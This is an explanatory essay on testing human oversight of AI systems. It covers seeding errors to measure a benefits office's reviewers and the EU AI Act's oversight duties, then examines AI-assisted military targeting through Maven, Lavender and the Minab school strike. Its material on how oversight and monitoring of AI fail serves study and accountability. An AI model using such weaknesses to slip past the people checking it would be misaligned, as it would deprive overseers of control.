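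Finally, the office can trace its last 50 rejections through to the letter or payment, recording whether the outcome changed, how long that took and whether anybody criticised the reviewer. This check comes last because a supervisor may be right to reinstate a rejected recommendation, and the seeded errors show how often reviewers reject good ones. If there are very few rejections to trace, a reviewer can reject a test file and see what happens to it.

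### How to seed errors

A seeded error must never reach a real person. The safest material is a copy of a closed file with the identifying details changed. If the reviewer approves the wrong recommendation, the software should block it before it produces a letter or changes a payment, and the office should check that the block works before the test begins. Reviewers sometimes phone claimants to ask for a missing document, so the phone number in the file has to reach someone on the test team.

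Reviewers should know that the office seeds errors but not which files contain them. An outdated form or an oddly plain name will reveal a seeded file, and reviewers will soon tell each other what to look for. One person outside the team can keep the list of seeded files.

The errors also have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A benefits test that contains only wrong figures could therefore miss a serious weakness, such as failing to notice that a medical letter is missing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged almost everything would also have scored well. The office should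 include files with correct recommendations so that it can measure false alarms.

Some errors should favour the office and others the claimant. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If the benefits office's reviewers catch most wrongful payments but few wrongful refusals, giving them more time is unlikely to close the gap, and the office should look at what its managers reward.

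### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors. The result is 60%, but their true catch rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of seeded errors and *z* is 1.96. For 12 of 20, the range is roughly 39% to 78%. For 60 of 100, it narrows to roughly 50% to 69%. An office that hopes for a catch rate of 75% could not rule it out after the smaller test but could after the larger one.

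At five seeded errors a day, the office would need 20 working days to reach 100. Fully checking all five would take one of the team's 24 working hours each day. The seeded errors would raise the share of wrong recommendations only from 8% to just under 9%. Keeping the increase small matters because people catch more errors when errors are common, so a test in which half the files were wrong would overstate how well the reviewers normally catch them.

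One hundred cases are enough to estimate the team's catch rate but not each reviewer's. A reviewer who catches 15 of her 25 cases could have a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 77%, so the results are a poor basis for judging her performance.

Measuring the wrongful override rate takes even more cases. If reviewers reject five of 100 recommendations known to be correct, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. With a catch rate of 75%, the reviewers improve accuracy only if their wrongful override rate is below about 6.5%, so the test does not establish whether they help. An easier method is to have experts re-examine the real rejections in the log, count the mistaken ones, and divide that count by the estimated number of correct recommendations the reviewers handled.

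### Changing one condition, then two

A catch rate measures how much gets past the reviewers. To find out why, the office has to change their working conditions and measure again.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test with an AI model as the reviewer. Each draft contained at most one wrong figure, and the model could check a limited number of lines in company accounts. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. It missed errors only when it hadn't checked the relevant line. People are less dependable and may open the right page but still miss the mistake. An office can distinguish these two failures by recording which documents each reviewer opens.

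Suppose that the benefits office tests two remedies. One gives reviewers 12 minutes per file, with a window and a workload to match. The other has them record their own answer before they see the recommendation. The office tries each remedy alone and then both together, with these invented catch rates:

| | Recommendation shown first | Reviewer answers first |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual pace** | 25% | 35% |
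| **12 minutes per file** | 30% | 60% |

More time adds five percentage points on its own, and answering first adds ten on its own. If the two effects added up, both remedies together would give 40%. The actual figure is 60%, and statisticians call the extra 20 points an interaction.

The two remedies probably depend on each other. A reviewer who has already seen the model's "refuse" has little reason to use her extra minutes. One who must answer first but in a hurry can only guess, and she gives up her guess when the model disagrees. A reviewer who has extra time and answers before seeing the model's answer works out one she can defend.

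Speed and bias were both at work, and either one alone was enough to cause most of the damage. If the office had tested only single remedies, its managers might have decided that neither was worth the cost. They might even have concluded that the reviewers were incapable, and then automated the decisions.

The test can't distinguish speed from scale, because a longer window and a shorter queue give a reviewer the same extra minutes. The office has to rely on the first two checks to separate speed from scale.

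Measuring an interaction also takes many seeded errors. With 100 in each of the four conditions, the five-point gain has a margin of error of about 12 points and the ten-point gain about 13, so either could be chance. The 35-point gain from both remedies is clear. The 20-point interaction has a margin of about 18, so even 400 seeded errors barely establish that it exists. An office that can't seed that many should compare its usual practice with both remedies at once. If the catch rate rises, it can remove one remedy at a time to see which it can do without.

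Seeded errors should make up the same share of files in every condition, because people's catch rate depends on how common errors are. If one file in 20 has a seeded error, four reviewers who each check 30 files a day will see six a day between them and need about 17 working days to reach 100. Somebody else has to handle the remaining files. The reviewers should also go through the conditions in different orders, so that one bad week or one strong reviewer doesn't decide the result.

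### Confidence, screens and unclear roles

Operators can work faster and feel more confident without catching more errors, so a buyer who measures only speed and confidence, which are easier to measure than the catch rate, could wrongly conclude that oversight has improved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual long display of the agent's steps, participants missed small but important errors. With a new interface that explicitly stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

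*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study with a similar warning. Its 36 participants oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. They had run generic checks that were not suited to finding those defects. In the benefits office, a reviewer might confirm that every form is signed and feel that she has checked the claim.

Some people do not know what they are supposed to check. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops with experts in psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases, looking for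 the AI's particular weaknesses, and choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though the last approach leaves the difficult answers unchecked. Participants also asked for a clearer understanding of their responsibilities and of what the AI could do. The workshops explored what overseers need, so they do not establish which approach catches the most errors.

Two overseers can also each assume that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for recording who monitors a system, which signals they receive and what they can do about a problem. They applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk of diffused responsibility between two designated overseers. Seeded errors might show that such a team catches little, but a written account of their roles would make it easier to see why.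 The template is a planning aid, and trying it on four cases does not show that it reduces harm.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems (text reproduced in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely.

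*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The paper interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. It notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach to classification. Under the draft, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot actually overturn the output.

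Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. The benefits office's model would probably fall into the first group.

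The five checks would provide evidence on much of what Article 14 requires. The prediction check tests whether reviewers understand the model's limits, and tracing rejections tests whether they can reverse its output. The office could test whether reviewers can stop the model by having one suspend it on a quiet day and timing how long its recommendations continue to take effect.

Automation bias is harder to assess. The article asks people to remain aware of it, but Vicente and Matute's third experiment suggests that awareness offers limited protection, so reviewers could pass a written test on automation bias and still catch few seeded errors.

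The article also doesn't set a minimum catch rate. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. Checklists, they write, are cheap but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments measure that directly, but they require expertise and their results may not apply to another workplace. One solution they suggest is to start with a checklist and run an experiment if the results are unclear. That would be too lenient for the benefits office, which could truthfully tick "staff have received training" and "a stop button exists" while its reviewers caught only a quarter of the errors. When mistakes can cost people their income, a clear checklist result is a weak reason to skip the experiment.

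Finding the cause also helps show who must act. If reviewers miss errors because the screen hides the relevant facts, the provider may need to redesign the screen. If four people have to review 600 files, the problem lies with the deployer, and a better screen won't solve it.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) comes closer to the approach described here. It recommends planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, setting a maximum workload per shift, and running periodic tests without the system. It also suggests tracking error detection and override frequency. Managers should keep these two figures together, because override frequency alone has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. The EDPS wrote the checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions and states that it is not a formal compliance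 tool.

### Checks over a system's life

The AutoPractices Project divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages, from planning to retirement, and links its recommendations at each stage to the three parts of agency. Before development begins, decision-makers should define where they will use the system and consider whether routine use would weaken human skills. During procurement, users should help determine how much human intervention the work requires.

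During testing, the project recommends trying the interface with users, measuring performance with precise metrics in varied scenarios, and commissioning independent audits rather than simply trusting the vendor's claims. Once the system is in use, people need ways to slow it down, override it or switch it off, and they should keep records and share them with those who build and test it. The organisation should test the system again after an update. Bode also recommends that operators cross-check outputs against other sources and have a way to contest them.

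The project's contributors based these recommendations on their experience and did not test them in experiments. The recommendations are separate from legal obligations, and each organisation has to work out the details. For the benefits office, they are most useful as a guide to when to run the checks. It should have run the first two before signing the contract, when it could still have negotiated the window or bought fewer recommendations. It should repeat the seeded errors and the prediction check after each update, since reviewers may have learned the weaknesses of the previous version.

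### Where the tests can mislead

People may behave differently when they know that some files are tests. Airports deliberately use this effect by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images. Their software immediately tells the screener whether she found the weapon, which the EDPS describes as a way to keep people attentive. Because seeded errors also make reviewers more alert, the catch rate may fall if the office stops seeding them after a month, so it is better to continue with a few each week. Immediate feedback also trains the reviewers, so the office should withhold it while comparing conditions and give it afterwards.

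Seeding errors in ordinary work is still a more realistic test than most existing research offers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that oversight research consists largely of conceptual work and of controlled studies that use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. But even a workplace test covers only part of a reviewer's job. It would not show, for example, whether she notices that people from one district have stopped applying.

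Many decisions have no known right answer. For example, two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether a claimant has made a reasonable effort to find work. The office can seed only files on which several experts independently agree, so the catch rate will cover only the clear cases. For contested cases, it can create pairs of files that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the claimant's name, and give them to reviewers at random. Systematic differences between the decisions would show that something is wrong, whichever answer is right, but reviewers who treat both files the same way may still be consistently unfair. Langer and colleagues also point out that the various definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once.

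A test can also include only the errors its designers have thought of. Recording when real errors are found helps fill that gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect was found during review, after review or once the product was in use. The benefits office could record whether a reviewer, a later audit or an appeal exposed each mistake. This record would understate how many errors get through, because some claimants never appeal. But the office can add each new kind of error found this way to the next month's seeded files.

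## AI-assisted military targeting as a case

The benefits office can run the five checks on itself, but armed forces keep most of the data needed for such checks secret. Outsiders trying to find out whether people still decide what to attack therefore have to rely on official statements, journalism and leaks.

### From sensor data to the commander's approval

The system with the fullest public record is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply AI to targeting. More than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

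Maven gathers data from more than 179 feeds, including radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications, says Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The software combines them into a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Computer vision, which recognises objects in images, marks possible targets such as vehicles. Users can then move a detection into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Before Maven, they did this by hand across eight or nine separate systems, a Pentagon official says in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

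Fixed targets such as barracks usually come from lists rather than new detections. Analysts have compiled these lists over years and military lawyers have examined them, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Maven can suggest both listed and detected targets and help staff rank them, while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise relevant documents. The software also proposes which unit should attack, from what direction and with which munitions. A commander then approves or rejects the strike.

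This chain has several operators, including the analyst who accepts a detection, the targeter who puts it on a list and the commander who approves the strike. The commander may deliberate carefully over the list but never learn what the software left off it. An essay in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, calls this the "triage trap".

Even a correct detection can lead to a terrible decision, because detecting a vehicle does not identify the people inside it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven correctly detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. By the survivor's account, the vehicle was carrying him and two other farm labourers home from an olive press. The other two died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected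 his claim.

### How many targets, and how much time

In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Manson says Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 with them.

Suppose that one team had to review all of these targets in 12-hour shifts. Its members could give each target this much working time:

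| Targets a day | Team of 2,000 | Team of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 | almost 5 hours | 3 minutes |

Nobody has shown that 20 people ever reviewed 5,000 real targets in a day. The staffing figure describes one army corps, the daily totals describe what the system can handle, and other people review targets later in the chain. But if both efficiency claims were true of the same team, the human attention given to each target would fall by a factor of 500.

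The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The essay in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds per decision. This is the average interval between decisions, not the time available to review each target. If 50 people worked in parallel around the clock, each could spend 72 minutes on a target at the same overall pace. Many of the first day's targets had probably also been on lists for years. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson cautions that the first day's total need not be due to AI.

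Thirteen thousand strikes in a month is about 430 a day, far below the 5,000 targets that Maven can reportedly process. If the system proposed anywhere near 5,000, most of its targets were never struck. Commanders may have used their judgement to reject doubtful targets, but a shortage of missiles could explain the gap even if they used none.

There is better evidence that the work has become faster. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that AI cuts some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. The added speed may be harmless if the process is copying coordinates from one program to another, but not if it is confirming that a building is still a barracks. To apply the first check, an outsider would need to know how long a proper review takes and how long reviewers had, and Central Command's statement includes neither.

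### One targeter's account

Manson describes an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

This is one man's experience, retold by a journalist. The account doesn't establish how many of the targets were wrong, how long he had to review each one, or whether anyone rejected them later. A careful targeter would also accept a long run of recommendations if almost all of them were good. His move from doubt to routine approval looks like complacency, and the lack of reasons for the recommendations suggests opacity. Asking him to predict where the system fails would help distinguish the two.

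Old accuracy figures suggest that analysts could make more mistakes if they routinely accepted Maven's output. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, in which Maven correctly identified roughly 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven fell below 30%. An analyst who normally got 84% right would drop to about 60% by accepting all of Maven's identifications. The current system may be much better. The figures also cover only the identification of objects, not whether a correctly identified truck is military or civilian.

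### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about hurried approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants as potential targets. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. According to the report, the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

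If that is accurate, the check could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman, and it would always miss a man misidentified because he shared a militant's name.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

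The 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer describing his own practice, so it doesn't show how the whole army worked. The military's reply cites its directives, which show only what analysts were supposed to do. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required an independent examination and some units skipped it under pressure. They would still conflict over what Lavender is, because a database that merely collects intelligence would not have an error rate for marking people as militants.

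### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and concluded that the strike relied on outdated targeting data.

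The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016. US military records still listed the site as a Guard facility.

Journalists have given two accounts of AI's part in the strike. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts who had missed the changes in the images or failed to update the target database. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that smaller failures had added up. They said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets, the intelligence was old, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff, and personnel had relied too much on AI. Maven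 had recommended the school's site as a target for the first day, according to EconoTimes' summary of the Bloomberg investigation, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts are compatible, because the first concerns where the error came from and the second why nobody caught it. Together, they suggest that people classified the site as military years before the war, Maven carried that classification into its recommendations, and people approved the strike. No published official finding establishes that AI chose the school, or even that it played the smaller role the officials describe. Many outlets have repeated the officials' account, but most cite the same Bloomberg investigation and so don't independently confirm it.

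Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, according to the officials, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. That would be an error of omission. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both statements are true, the staff and Palantir each left it to the other to check the intelligence.

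CNN's sources describe almost the opposite mistake, in which officials ignored correct information from a machine, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. As The New Arab relays their account, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials bypassed them for "expediency". Perhaps the platform flagged so many old records that a hurried team dismissed all the warnings and trusted Maven to catch the serious problems, although no source has said so. The remedy depends on what happened. Training in Maven's limits would help staff who trusted it too much, but staff who had no time to act on a warning would need a rule that holds the strike until somebody has verified the record.

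More time would not have been enough without better information. A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the attack. But the school appeared in Iranian business listings, so a reviewer who thought to search for it could have found it.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. A later test casts doubt on the claim about the images. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked several models to identify military targets in satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separated the school from the base. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69%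 of trials when told that the images were real, more often than any other model. The scenario was simplified, and some prompts limited the answer to three targets. The test also has no bearing on what happened in February, since Anthropic released that model only in September. But it suggests that showing a model newer images would not have reliably prevented the mistake.

The Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, officials said, but senior Pentagon officials planned to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by late November.

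### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi wrote *Maven's dawn* (November 2026) for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm in war. *Maven's dawn* reports that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after Maven's AI arrived there in December 2017, and finds no evidence that AI reduced that harm. The US military has not revealed which strikes the software assisted, so the argument depends on when the AI arrived.

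That makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed at the time. In March 2017, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes went up. Suppose one strike in ten kills civilians. A rise from 20 strikes a year to 50 would increase the number of strikes that kill civilians from two to five, even if no individual strike had become more dangerous. Project Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Looser practices could have both increased civilian deaths and made Somalia a convenient place to try out new software.

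Deaths per strike would not settle the question either, because AI that finds targets faster may enable strikes that would not otherwise have happened, which can increase total deaths even as each strike becomes more precise. A better study would compare assisted and unassisted strikes in the same months under the same rules, and separately estimate how many strikes would have happened without AI. Both steps require the classified records. For now, the Airwars analysis is a good reason to doubt confident claims that AI has made strikes safer for civilians, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the additional deaths.

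### Positions on human control

US officials say people are in charge. "AI is not making lethal decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision at Minab. None of the reporting on the strike contradicts him. The law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions, which gives them a strong reason to take care. Lyngaas notes that the law sets no other explicit limits on where in the targeting process armed forces may use AI.

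Critics accept that a person approves the strike but doubt that approval amounts to control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), announced a congressional hearing on the human rights implications of military AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that the witnesses who appeared on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough, because targeting may move faster than people can authenticate. This is Bode's concern about nominal control. Laboratory experiments give it considerable support, since people with much more time and much easier questions often follow wrong advice, but the experiments do not show how often commanders do so.

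Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in O'Connor's article that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, a targeter who rejects a doubtful target lowers the number leaders use to measure success, and so faces pressure much like that on a caseworker with a daily quota.

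A third group thinks armed forces can keep human judgement if they reorganise it. The essay in War on the Rocks argues that Western militaries cannot combine their present oversight with targeting at machine speed, so governments should agree now which judgements must remain human. It gives the example of an enemy commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire. A strike on him may be lawful and still destroy the talks, and no algorithm can weigh the strike against the talks. The essay also proposes using AI to challenge each recommendation during the process. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, puts more emphasis on training people to find the right balance with machines. The West Point experiment is consistent with that view but does not show that training works.

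The most promising feature of the proposal is that an AI challenger could make checking less work. But if it uses the same outdated database as the system that proposed the target, it will probably produce the same result. At Minab, it would have needed an independent source, such as a recent image or the school's public listing. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody has published how many it missed or how many sound targets it flagged. Staff who already expected Maven to catch outdated data may rely on it even more now that it has a function for doing so.

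### Records that would settle the matter

Most of these disagreements are about facts that a targeting system could log automatically or an independent team could establish.

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| How long each reviewer had a target open, and which documents they opened | Did anyone have time to check it, and did they? |
| Number of reviewers on duty and targets sent to each | Could the team have reviewed them all? |
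| Rejections at each stage, with the reasons | Does review change which targets forces strike? |
| Independent audits of random samples of accepted and rejected targets | How many errors do reviewers catch, and how many sound targets do they reject? |
| Date on which someone last verified each target, and every warning that staff dismissed | Did people knowingly use old intelligence? |
| Saved copies of the recommendations and the software version | What did AI contribute to a particular strike? |

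Like agreement rates, rejection rates mean little without the error audits. Review times can mislead too, because a target may sit open on a screen while the reviewer does something else.

The audits would have to be large. If independent analysts re-examined 300 randomly chosen targets and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or up to 130 wrong targets among 13,000. The audits should include targets that commanders approved but forces never struck, because there may be little left to inspect after a strike. Armed forces could also plant errors in exercises, where approving a wrong target harms nobody, although crews may be more careful there than in the first hours of a war.

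Secrecy explains why the public cannot see the individual files, but it is a weaker reason for withholding totals, since a typical review time or an overall rejection rate need not reveal any target. Inspectors with security clearance could examine the files and publish only the totals. In Congress, a draft House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. Democratic lawmakers have also written to defence officials about possible errors in AI-assisted operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026). The most useful records on Minab would be the logs from the days before the strike, which could show when Maven recommended the school as a target, who dismissed any warnings about its file, and how long anyone spent reading it.
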